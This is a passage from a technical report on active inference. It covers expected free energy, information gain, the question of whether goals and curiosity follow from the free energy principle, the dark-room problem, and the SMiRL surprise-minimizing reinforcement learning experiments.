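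The standard active inference scheme has this flaw. It scores every sequence, adds up $e^{-G}$ for each action over the sequences that begin with it, and takes the action with the largest sum. As $\beta$ grows, the sequences with the highest expected reward dominate the sums, so the agent takes door B. It plans again in the next room, but by then it can no longer earn 1. With only one step to plan, there is nothing to react to, and the scheme is optimal. Da Costa and colleagues show that it is not guaranteed to be optimal over longer horizons.

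Sophisticated inference, a recursive scheme that Friston and others introduced in 2021, fixes the problem. It starts with the last decision and finds the best action in every state the agent might be in. It then scores the previous decision assuming the agent will later take those actions, and repeats this step back to the present. In the example, the agent first works out which button to press in each room, then scores door A as a guaranteed reward of 1. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, this procedure coincides with backward induction and maximizes expected reward over any finite horizon.

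These strong results apply to an ideal agent. In practice, an agent using sophisticated inference usually approximates its beliefs, and how much reward it gets depends on how good the approximation is. Looking far ahead also takes a lot of computation. With four possible actions, there are more than a million sequences of ten steps. Designers can reduce the work by planning at several levels of detail, searching only promising branches, or training a neural network to propose plans. Reinforcement learning agents that plan with a model have the same difficulty and use many of the same remedies.

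When several actions earn the same maximum reward, the entropy term breaks the tie in favor of the action that leaves the agent's future states most varied, however large $\beta$ is. With hidden states, the agent also favors observations that will show clearly which state it is in. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, which is relevant to whether such agents would seek power. That description slightly overstates the effect, because entropy measures how unpredictable the future is, and an unpredictable future need not contain any choices. For example, an elevator that stops at a random floor has higher entropy than one that waits for instructions on the ground floor, even though only the second lets its passenger choose a floor.

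### Information gain as a substitute for foresight

A reward maximizer in an environment with hidden states also has a reason to gather information, since knowing more helps it earn more later. A common test is a T-shaped maze in which one arm contains a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of −1. The agent has two moves and can't leave either arm after entering it, but it can first visit a cue that shows where the reward is. Guessing has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$, while visiting the cue first leads to a certain 1, so an expected-utility agent that plans two moves ahead will go to the cue. Comparisons with active inference sometimes overlook this. Kuhn discusses a 2022 book chapter in which an expected-utility agent did badly at this task because it valued visiting the cue and waiting in the center equally.

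In another version the agent can leave an arm, so it has time to correct a mistake. Guessing immediately then gives a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and visiting the cue gives 1. An agent that maximizes plain reward is indifferent between the two, but even slight risk aversion makes it visit the cue. Kuhn's examples suggest that the fair comparison is between active inference and a reward maximizer that takes into account what it will learn.

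Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes that comparison. Reinforcement learning theory handles hidden states by treating the agent's belief as the state, because the belief summarizes everything the agent has observed so far. Wei shows that expected free energy fits the same framework, with a reward that depends on the current belief $b$ and the action $a$:

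$$R(b,a) = \mathbb{E}[\ln C(o')] + IG(b,a)$$

where $o'$ is the next observation and $IG$ is the information gain.

The standard active inference planner also differs from the optimal one because it projects its belief forward as if it would never make another observation. Without a bonus for information gain, such a planner assigns no value to the cue in the maze, much like the agent in the 2022 chapter. With the bonus, a perfectly reliable cue is worth 0.69 nats more than waiting in the center, so the agent visits it, as it would if it had planned for future observations. It then updates its belief and goes to the correct arm.

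This is what Wei means by saying that expected free energy approximates the optimal policy through information gain. Wei measures the quality of the approximation by regret, the return an agent loses by not following the optimal policy. All the agents in the comparison know how the world works and update their beliefs correctly. Wei proves separate upper bounds on regret for the naive planner, which has no bonus, and the planner with the bonus.

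The naive planner's bound has two parts. One reflects how much its valuations disagree with the optimal agent's choices. The other is proportional to the information the optimal agent expects to gain, the size of the largest reward, and the square of the planning horizon. The horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. The bonus lowers the bound by an amount proportional to the same information and to the horizon, not its square.

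With rewards no larger than 1, the bonus reduces the second part of the bound by only about 1 percent at a discount factor of 0.99, and by about 11 percent at 0.9. The bounds limit worst-case regret, so a smaller bound for one agent does not prove that its actual regret is lower.

The theorem also needs several assumptions, which Wei acknowledges are conservative:

- Preferences must be strong enough that, on average along the optimal agent's path, what an observation adds in expected reward is at least as large as the information gain it uses up.
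- The part of the bound that concerns disagreement with the optimal agent must be no larger for the planner with the bonus than for the naive one. This is plausible, but it assumes some of what one would like to prove.
- Every action that the agents or the optimal policy would take must yield at least 2 nats of information, about as much as learning which of seven equally likely possibilities is true.
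- Neither planner may visit any combination of belief and action too much more often than the optimal policy does.

Wei points out that in many tasks the hidden information soon runs out, and then all three agents behave almost identically. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why the information term helps than as a guarantee of good performance. A simulation cited by Da Costa and colleagues is consistent with that reading. When the preferences were over outcomes, an active inference agent behaved similarly to a Bayesian reinforcement learner that explores by sampling from its beliefs.

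Wei's analysis also helps explain why infinitely sharp preferences don't fix the standard scheme. When the reward is multiplied by $\beta$, the information bonus has a relative weight of $1/\beta$. Sharpening the preferences by raising $\beta$ therefore shrinks the bonus relative to the reward, and in the limit only the naive planner is left. A standard active inference agent may therefore do best at a moderate value of $\beta$, where the information bonus is still large enough to make up for the agent's lack of foresight.

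Sophisticated inference has the opposite problem. It already anticipates what it will learn, so it values information for the resulting reward, and the bonus then counts the same information again. At low $\beta$, the agent may keep gathering information when it should be doing the task. Sharper preferences bring it closer to the optimal policy.

### Someone still has to choose the preferences

One of the main practical arguments for active inference is that it avoids the difficult job of writing a reward function. De Vries lists this among its advantages because the objective is always free energy and does not have to be redesigned for each task. The agent can also learn some parameters of its preferences from experience. De Vries hopes that a designer will one day specify only the desired end states of a cleaning robot, for example, and let the robot learn the rest of the model.

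The formulas for free energy and return are both the same for every task. The task determines $C$ in the first and the reward in the second, and each can be converted into the other. The logarithm of $C_\beta$ is $\beta R$ plus a constant, and Da Costa and colleagues say that one can interpret log preferences as rewards and rewards as log preferences. If a designer forgets to account for a vase that a cleaning robot might knock over, the vase will be missing from both the reward and $C$.

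*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes how designers choose $C$, which they generally have to do in advance. They decide how much probability to concentrate on the goal. A "hard" goal puts nearly all of it on one state, and a "soft" goal spreads it over several. They also decide whether to use the same preferences throughout or give the agent a series of intermediate goals. Designers of reward functions make a similar choice between a single reward at the end and smaller rewards along the way. Torresan and colleagues find that researchers have hardly studied how to make these choices.

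Researchers who test active inference agents in environments built for reinforcement learning often keep the environment's reward function. They treat the reward signal as one more observation and set $C$ so that the agent prefers to observe high rewards. Torresan and colleagues note that whether such an agent has intermediate goals depends on how the environment's designer wrote the reward function.

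Preference distributions require some decisions that rewards do not. The designer has to choose $\beta$, which determines how much reward the agent will give up for information or variety. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves an ordinary reward maximizer's choices unchanged, but it makes an active inference agent seek information much less. De Vries is right that information gain is part of the objective and needs no separate bonus, but its weight still depends on how sharply peaked the designer makes the preference distribution.

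The agent's goal also depends on how the designer divides up the possible outcomes. If "tidy" and "untidy" have equal rewards, each gets a preferred probability of one half. If the designer splits "untidy" into "clothes on the floor" and "books on the floor", with the same reward for each, all three outcomes get one third, and the agent now aims for a room that is untidy two-thirds of the time. A reward maximizer would be indifferent between the outcomes under either description. Designers who notice this effect can correct for it by adjusting the probabilities.

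Active inference has an advantage when the desired result is itself a distribution. Someone who wants a robot to patrol four corridors equally often can give each corridor a preferred probability of 25 percent, whereas a fixed reward for each corridor gives a maximizer no reason to divide its time evenly. For most tasks, though, people want the best outcome as reliably as possible, so they need to give the agent sharp preferences. The better such an agent plans, the more closely it will behave like a maximizer of the corresponding reward.

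## Whether goals and curiosity follow from minimizing surprise

Proponents often say that both parts of expected free energy, the preferences and the information gain, follow from the free energy principle, so goals and curiosity come from a single drive to minimize surprise. If they are right, we could predict something about any agent that persists, including agents nobody has built yet, whereas if the formula is just a sensible design, it applies only to the agents that use it.

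Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) summarize the usual argument in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. According to the principle, everything about an agent changes to minimize free energy, including whatever determines its plans. Expecting to follow plans with high free energy would contradict this, so an agent must expect to minimize its future free energy, averaged over the observations it might receive. The argument then assumes that this average is the score $G$ from the last section, but Millidge and colleagues show that the two are different.

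### Which belief goes into the formula

Variational free energy compares the agent's model with the belief it holds after an observation. The most direct way to extend this to the future is to keep the same form and average over the observations that a plan is likely to produce. Millidge and colleagues call the result the free energy of the future:

$$F_{\text{future}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

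Here $\tilde p(o,s)$ is the agent's model with its preferences written in as if they were predictions. Expected free energy looks almost identical:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

The only difference is that $G$ uses the agent's belief before the observation. Writing $IG$ for information gain, the two scores expand to

$$F_{\text{future}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde p(o \mid s)] + IG(\pi)$$

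$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] - IG(\pi)$$

The agent wants a low score, so information gain is a cost in $F_{\text{future}}$ and a benefit in $G$.

The penalty comes from the complexity term in ordinary variational free energy, which measures how much the agent has changed its beliefs. After an observation, this term keeps the agent from revising its beliefs more than the evidence warrants. But when the agent is planning, it can choose what to observe, so it can also keep complexity low by avoiding observations that would change its beliefs.

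Suppose a reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an agent can look at one of three lamps. The reliable lamp is red if the reward is on the left and green if it is on the right. The random lamp is red or green by chance, and the stuck lamp is always red. The agent has no preference between the colors.

| Lamp | Information gain | $F_{\text{future}}$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
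| Random | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

An agent that minimizes $F_{\text{future}}$ looks at the stuck lamp, which can't teach it anything, while one that minimizes $G$ looks at the reliable lamp.

This result depends on how the preferences enter the model. The expansion of $F_{\text{future}}$ splits $\tilde p(o,s)$ into the agent's forecast of the states and the probability of each observation given the state. The expansion of $G$ splits it into $C(o)$ and the belief after the observation. If $F_{\text{future}}$ uses this second split, the beliefs cancel, leaving only the expected $-\ln C$. Every lamp then scores 0.69, so the agent is indifferent to information instead of averse to it, and not curious in either case. Subtracting information gain from these equal scores gives the last column of the table exactly, which is why Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity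 in $G$ is there "by construction".

Variational free energy is useful partly because it is an upper bound on surprise. $F_{\text{future}}$ is likewise an upper bound on the expected surprise of future observations, but $G$ is not. If the agent infers hidden states accurately, $G$ equals expected surprise minus information gain, so the agent can lower $G$ by learning more, even if its expected surprise rises.

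Millidge and colleagues propose replacing it with the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. This divergence reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so an agent can use it for both perception and planning. It includes information gain but does not penalize ambiguity. In the lamp example, the reliable and random lamps both score 0 and the stuck lamp scores 0.69, so the agent has no preference between the first two. Three formulas that could each plausibly be called the free energy of a plan therefore give three different answers. Millidge and colleagues leave open whether the continuous-time mathematics behind the principle could show which is right.

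### Preferences are not predictions

Goals are no easier to derive. Some older papers treated an agent's preferences as the probabilities its own model gives to observations. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, cite one that compares the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs. They prove that equating preferences with the model's probabilities too literally removes the goal. Suppose the preferred model and the ordinary model agree on how probable each observation is in each state and how probable each state is after each observation. Then the agent's preferences over states must equal its prior beliefs about them. An agent that thought its house was probably cold would prefer it to be cold. Champion and colleagues note that recent work avoids this by keeping preferences separate from the agent's beliefs.

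The principle of minimizing surprise suggests where an animal's goals come from. A mammal whose body temperature has stayed near 37°C all its life can be said to prefer that temperature. A new robot has no such history, so someone has to specify its preferences.

Even then, some preferences don't fit the model. Suppose a thermometer reads correctly 60 percent of the time, and the designer wants it to read "warm" 80 percent of the time. A room that was always warm would produce that reading only 60 percent of the time. Solving for the preferred probability of a warm room gives 200 percent, with −100 percent for a cold one. With this thermometer, a preference for how often it reads "warm" corresponds to a preference about the room only if it is between 40 and 60 percent.

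The heater sensor in the last section was right 90 percent of the time, so it was compatible with the 80/20 preferences there but would not have been compatible with 99/1. This limits the advice to use sharp preferences, because no noisy sensor is compatible with arbitrarily sharp preferences over its readings. Champion and colleagues stress that an agent with incompatible preferences can still plan well. The conflict arises when a design or a proof requires preferences over both observations and states. Champion and colleagues consider it safer to define preferences over states, although this is difficult when a neural network has learned the states and nobody knows what they represent.

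The same mismatch affects the derivation of $G$. Champion and colleagues find that the literature justifies a version that adds risk over states to ambiguity, assuming that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states at some future time. But this version is only an upper bound on the one with risk over observations, which equals preferred outcomes plus information gain. So the formula with an explicit curiosity term still has no derivation from first principles.

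### Adding curiosity to the model

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) traces the usual formula to two approximations. The first assumes that future observations won't change the agent's beliefs about hidden states. The second replaces the agent's model of the future with its preferred observations combined with the beliefs it would hold after seeing them. Together they imply that observations carry no information about states, so the information gain the derivation is meant to produce would be zero.

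Without these approximations, Kenny derives risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted observations. This sum is again $F_{\text{future}}$, for an agent with preferences over states, and its entropy term favors monotonous observations. Kenny's proposal drops that term and uses a single divergence for both perception and planning, without relying on expected free energy or the free energy principle.

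Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, in the account of the principle introduced earlier, base their derivation on physics. Champion and colleagues explain that the different versions of $G$ coincide in this derivation if random fluctuations are vanishingly small and the agent senses the world almost without error. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant under these conditions, and keep it in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations. That is reasonable engineering, but the derivation is strongest for agents to whom curiosity matters least, because they have very little left to find out about their current state.

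*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) is the most complete recent attempt. It still minimizes variational free energy but changes the model by adding "epistemic priors", which make a plan more probable if it keeps future states varied, leads to unambiguous states or lets the agent learn about unknown features of its environment. With these priors, minimizing variational free energy amounts to minimizing expected free energy plus a complexity penalty.

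Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce this result. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs the agent reaches by using them, so the algorithm has to search for beliefs and priors that fit each other. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) shows that keeping the original model and adding entropy corrections to its free energy gives the same objective. The priors therefore seem to be just these extra terms, written into the model instead.

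Epistemic priors worked in a T-shaped maze. In 200 runs, the agent with these priors always visited the cue and found the reward. Two agents without them never visited the cue, and they found the reward about half the time. In a larger task, an agent with a narrow field of view had to find a key and unlock a door. It succeeded 89 percent of the time with the priors, and so did an agent that had only a correction for planning under uncertainty. Nuijten and colleagues explain that both agents came across the key and door as they moved around, so extra curiosity made no difference.

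### How much the principle covers

Even a perfect derivation of goals and curiosity from the free energy principle would apply only to systems that the principle covers. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, argue that its mathematics applies to few real systems. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, use counterexamples to show that some steps in the principle's original derivation are not generally correct without unstated assumptions. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) lists the main points in dispute as the boundary between a system and its surroundings, the restrictions on how its states may circulate, and the step from random motion to inference.

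The boundary has to be a Markov blanket, which means that anyone who knows the state of the boundary learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. This condition is hard to meet. A robot can fail it just by remembering where it left a chair yesterday while its sensors point elsewhere, because its memory then carries information about the outside that the current state of its sensors and motors does not.

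The theory restricts circulation, which is motion between equally probable states, like walking around a hill at constant height. Living things have many such cycles, so a theory that permits only certain kinds may exclude many living things.

Aguilera and colleagues studied linear systems, which are among the simplest to analyze, and found an ambiguity in the equations for how a system's most probable state moves. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept these results as accurate but argue that they "do not undermine" the principle. They think the critics misread how surprise relates to free energy. Defenders have since moved to a formulation based on whole paths through time, so some earlier objections may no longer apply.

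Even where the mathematics applies, we may learn little from it about what happens inside the system. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, points out that the founding papers are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". *System-level nonequivalence* likewise notes that a system's surprise can equal its minimized free energy without the system carrying out any inference. Gomez-Marin, in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, warns that trying to understand everything in principle may explain nothing in practice.

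### Byrnes and Leventov on whether it helps

Steven Byrnes, who has a background in physics and writes about brain-like AI, makes that worry concrete in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. Byrnes accepts that the human cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. Byrnes calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, which its proponents accept, but doesn't think this alone makes it useless. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities, is also true by proof alone, and physicists use it because they would otherwise have to redo most of the proof each time. Byrnes has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain that was easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it.

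Byrnes also suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some behavior by looking for a very simple system that maintains itself without behaving that way. A thermostat comes close to being a counterexample for curiosity, because it keeps a room in its usual state but never explores.

A thermostat also shows why Byrnes finds the language of prediction unhelpful. If a heater comes on only when two thermostats both call for heat, anyone who thinks of this as a feedback system can see that the heater stays off whenever either thermostat is warm enough. Someone who thinks of the thermostats as predicting a constant temperature first has to work out what the pair predicts. Calling this "prediction" also blurs the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which does produce forecasts.

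Learning to predict and learning to act are also different problems. A forecaster can learn from the actual weather what a wrong forecast should have been, but someone whose action fails doesn't learn which action would have worked. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for the two problems, even if one equation describes both.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (Leventov, 2023) argues that a general framework is valuable because nobody knows what design advanced AI will have. Ordinary control theory suits systems that engineers assemble piece by piece, but Leventov thinks it gives a very incomplete picture of brains and trained neural networks. Even if perception and action use separate algorithms, they interact, so it makes sense to study them together as well. On testability, Leventov largely agrees with Friston and colleagues that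 scientists can test the specific theories they build from a principle.

Leventov's main evidence is DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which cultured neurons connected to a simulated game of Pong showed apparent learning within five minutes. Leventov thinks this is hard to explain without active inference. A commenter under the reply thought the neurons had improved only slightly, and couldn't see how to rule out a reinforcement learning explanation. The experiment would be stronger evidence if the two theories predicted different results.

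Leventov largely agrees with the critics that goals do not follow from the principle. In its newer form, the principle concerns a system's beliefs about what is happening outside it now. Active inference adds beliefs about the future and a rule for acting on them. Leventov finds the published argument from the principle to active inference unconvincing, and prefers to treat active inference as "merely inspired by" the principle. On this view, the preferences and the drive to minimize $G$ are assumptions, though Leventov considers them no more arbitrary than those of reinforcement learning.

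That seems the most defensible position. It also addresses an objection Byrnes added in 2024, that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. A planner with separate preferences can do both, but only because its designer supplied the goal.

### Safety depends on the chosen terms

If expected free energy is a design choice, we can't tell from the principle whether an agent that minimizes expected free energy is safe or dangerous. Its safety depends on its preferences, how much weight it gives to information, and how it treats ambiguity. The same terms would have the same effects in a reinforcement learner, since Wei showed that expected free energy can be written as a reward that depends on beliefs.

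Two household robots could have the same preferences but differ in whether their objective includes an information gain term. The robot with the term has a reason to open a locked cupboard simply because it doesn't know what is inside. The other will leave the cupboard alone unless opening it helps with a task. If the free energy principle applies to either robot, it applies to both, so we can't use it to predict which one will open the cupboard.

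## Why such agents do, or do not, retreat to a dark room

An input that never changes is the easiest kind to predict. If an agent's only aim is to keep its prediction errors low, it seems that it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Animals don't behave like this, and a robot that did would be useless. Critics of prediction-based theories of the brain call this the dark-room problem. It also arises for artificial agents, and it is fairly clear that only some designs retreat to the dark.

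### One choice, two designs

Suppose an agent can sit in a dark room or in a lit room that shows one of eight equally likely scenes at each step. Its average surprise has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(o)}[-\ln m(o)] = H[p(o)] + D_{KL}[p(o) \,\|\, m(o)]$$

Here $p(o)$ is how often each observation really occurs, and $m(o)$ is the probability that the agent's model assigns to it. The first term is the entropy of the input, and the second is the model's error about it.

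A surprise-minimizing agent learns $m$ from its own observations, so the model's error shrinks towards zero wherever the agent spends its time, and its average surprise approaches the entropy of its observations. That entropy is 0 nats per step in the dark room and $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats per step in the lit one, so the agent stays in the dark room.

An agent with fixed preferences uses $C$ in place of $m$. If its designer gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among the scenes, darkness has a surprisal of 4.6 nats at every step, however long the agent stays in it. The surprisal of each scene is only 2.09 nats, so the agent leaves.

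A learned model can behave like a fixed one for a while. Suppose the agent has seen each scene ten times and has never been in the dark. It estimates probabilities from its counts, adding one to each count so that no probability is zero. Its first dark step then has a surprisal of 4.49 nats, compared with 2.09 for another scene, almost exactly as in the fixed case. But every dark step makes the next one less surprising. By the thirteenth, darkness is less surprising than a scene, and after about 33 steps the agent's total surprisal is lower than it would have been in the light. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore stays in the lit room, while one that plans a hundred steps ahead moves to the dark room.

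Fixed preferences don't guarantee that an agent leaves the dark room either. Suppose the designer allows for some rest by assigning darkness a probability of 20 percent and each of eight scenes 10 percent. Darkness then has a surprise of 1.61 nats and each scene 2.30, so an agent that minimizes surprise under $C$ spends all of its time in the dark. A planner that minimizes expected free energy does better, because it compares how often each outcome would occur with its probability under $C$. Permanent darkness has a risk of 1.61 nats, against 0.22 for the lit room. With eight scenes, the agent that minimizes surprise stays in the dark once darkness has more than one ninth of the probability, while the planner stays only once it has more than half.

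### Surprising to whom?

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise exists only in relation to a model. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the stadium empty is surprised, even though the input is monotonous. On this view, critics who expect the agent to seek a dark room consider only the entropy of its input and leave out its model. Some animals do live in caves, and darkness doesn't surprise them because they evolved there. Friston writes that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", a tautology he says is deliberate.

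Thornton, the information theorist, thinks this replaces one difficulty with another. If an agent has no model beyond the frequencies of its raw input, it goes somewhere dark. If it can have any model, then any behavior minimizes surprise under some model, and the theory is true by definition. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football ground, all built to minimize surprise and looking at the same blob of pink pixels. One has a model of light and solid objects, finds pink slightly unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. A third expects checkered textures, so it wanders off and finds a tartan flag to look at. The last one understands football, realizes there is an elephant on the pitch, and flees.

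Friston replies that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Clark asks which of the many animals in a wood that model would be. The reply also doesn't help a designer much, because a camera that expects a blank wall and films one would have the lowest average surprise of all. Animals that behave this way starve, so evolution eliminates them, but a designer who wants footage of football has to select for it directly.

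*The Problems with Prediction* separates three worries that are often grouped together as the dark room problem: that a surprise minimizer should avoid all stimulation, that it would never explore or play, and that a theory flexible enough to avoid both of these problems has no content left. Friston's answer explains why an agent wouldn't avoid stimulation, provided that its model doesn't adapt to the dark, but does little to explain why it would explore. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats exploration as a separate question and dismisses the dark room itself as a misunderstanding of "surprise".

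### Curiosity and optimism

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) argues that the usual replies either fail or explain too much. Hunger doesn't get people out of the room, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Curiosity might get people out, but they also dance and give to charity, and it isn't clear that all of this improves their predictions in the long run. The remaining reply, that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms, explains too much.

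Sun and Firestone compare this claim to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behavior by reinforcement. Skinner said that people who talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them are reinforcing themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this explanation was either false or so loose that it would fit any behavior. The claim that people give to charity because they predict that they will do so seems to have the same fault.

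The objection is much weaker against an artificial agent whose designer wrote $C$ down in advance, because anyone can read $C$, predict what the agent should do and check whether it does. But Sun and Firestone are right that the answer is built in. The agent leaves the dark room because its designer set $C = 0.01$ for darkness.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues defend the reply from curiosity in *Curious Inferences*. To keep prediction error low over a long period, an agent has to learn about the world, so it will accept some surprise now to avoid more later. They formalize this with expected free energy, which is lower for actions that are expected to yield more information. In the example, suppose the agent has no preference between darkness and any of the scenes, so that $C$ gives each a probability of one ninth. Both rooms then score 2.20 nats before we count information gain. If each look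 at the lit room reveals a scene that the agent couldn't have known in advance, the information gain of 2.08 nats lowers that room's score to 0.12, and the agent goes there even though it has no preference for light.

This works only if the objective contains the information term. Seth and colleagues, including Millidge, say in their reply that the term arises naturally from the mathematics. But they cite a paper from the same year in which Millidge had argued that the term is there because the objective was defined to include it. An agent that minimized the free energy of the future instead would score 0 in the dark and 2.08 in the light, so it would stay in the dark. A surprise-minimizing agent's objective also lacks the information term.

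In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long run is. They also doubt that everything people do outside the room has predictive value. For example, someone with a terminal illness may take the trip they always wanted, and people reread poems they know by heart.

*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, gives the other reply, which is that agents leave the room because they hold optimistic predictions with high precision. For example, the body expects adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and the resulting error drives the search for food. Some optimistic predictions do change with evidence. A child who expects to be a math whiz but turns out not to be very good will revise the expectation, which Van de Cruys and colleagues describe as a goal turning into a belief. They also suggest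 that agents enjoy reducing error faster than expected, which they can't do in a room where there is no error to reduce.

Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip with the right electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs to the dark room, and call it the Homeostatic Room. An agent whose optimism covers only its bodily needs should be content there, yet most people would want to leave. If the optimism also covers hikes and friends, the theory has to include a list of everything the person wants, and what counts as optimistic differs between a hermit and a party-goer. They conclude that this reintroduces desires under another name. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which defends the free energy framework, also rejects the word "optimism", because nobody would use it for an agent that expects to sit in the dark and goes there by the same mechanism.

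Their other objection is about pessimism. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may bring less cash to prevent it. If predictions cause their own fulfillment, the prediction should make this person drink more. This is a good objection to agents that use a single expectation as both forecast and goal, like the temperature agent at 35 degrees. If a household robot of that kind came to expect to spill the coffee, it would have a reason to spill it. A planner with a separate $C$ can forecast a spill, compare it with its preference for a clean floor, and use a lid.

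So the optimistic predictions of Van de Cruys and colleagues describe agents with fixed preferences. Their reply works for those agents but does not work for an agent that learns all its expectations, because its optimism would fade like the child's belief about math. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* draws a similar distinction by showing that preferences change where the minimum of free energy lies. Without preferences, the minimum is just a good fit between the agent's beliefs and its surroundings.

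Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, instead blame the assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world, and they explore this diagnosis with a simulated agent. Their diagnosis fits the formula above, since an accurate model removes the error term and leaves only entropy to minimize. An inaccurate model keeps the agent moving, as it did with the car that expected to reach the top of the hill. But a planner with a perfectly accurate model of a dark room can also leave it, because its preferences are in a separate part of its design.

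An active inference agent can still retreat to a dark room, depending on where its preferences $C$ come from. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that derives its preferences from its own learned model, so that it favors the transitions the model considers most likely. If it then minimizes expected free energy in the standard way, it stays where it predicts the least surprise. To prevent this, FEPS uses a scaling parameter that makes the agent choose actions expected to improve its model.

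### SMiRL and the need for an unstable world

By this reasoning, SMiRL, the surprise-minimizing agent from the beginning of the report, should find a corner and stay there. Berseth and colleagues agree that it might do so in a quiet environment, so they put it in environments where doing nothing leads to surprise.

SMiRL's reward is the log probability of each state under a model that starts afresh in every episode. In Tetris, the model records how often each of the board's 40 cells has been full. If a cell was full in 10 percent of past frames, it contributes −0.11 to the reward when empty and −2.30 when full, so filling it lowers the reward by about 2.2 nats. Blocks keep falling whatever the agent does, so it has to clear rows to keep the board looking familiar. For Doom and the simulated humanoid, the model fits a bell curve to each feature of the state.

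The agent also receives the model's parameters and the step number as inputs. This lets it learn how its actions will change its expectations, so it can accept surprise now to make the future more predictable.

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two agents that seek novelty and with an "oracle" trained on the real task reward. One novelty seeker, ICM, earns a bonus for failing to predict the effects of its actions. The other, random network distillation or RND, comes from Yuri Burda and colleagues and earns a bonus for observations unlike those it has seen before. The results in each environment were as follows:

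- In Tetris, after 3,000 training epochs, SMiRL played almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched the oracle. The novelty seekers built ever more varied piles of blocks and their scores got worse.
- In two Doom scenarios where enemies throw fireballs, SMiRL learned to dodge. An explosion changes the picture a lot, so avoiding damage also avoids surprise.
- The humanoid started out sliding towards a cliff at 1 meter per second, or on a treadmill moving backwards at the same speed, or on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three, averaged over 12 runs. The novelty seekers jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, because there are many different ways to fall.
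- In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and the way to a safe room leads through doors that move between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to look for the doors, accepting more surprise early on and much less later.

To measure how unstable an environment is, Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states that each agent visited, subtracted the entropy for an agent acting at random, and added the two differences. A negative sum means that an agent has more room to reduce disorder than to increase it.

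| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend The Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| River Raid (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris and the two Doom scenarios, a novelty seeker can hardly add to the disorder that random play already produces. In Berzerk, by contrast, random play is already nearly as orderly as SMiRL can make it, so an agent that minimizes surprise has little to improve. In River Raid, SMiRL produced more disorder than the random agent. Berseth and colleagues chose their main tasks because they were unstable, and expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. Their results therefore show only that surprise minimization can produce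 skill in the right environment.

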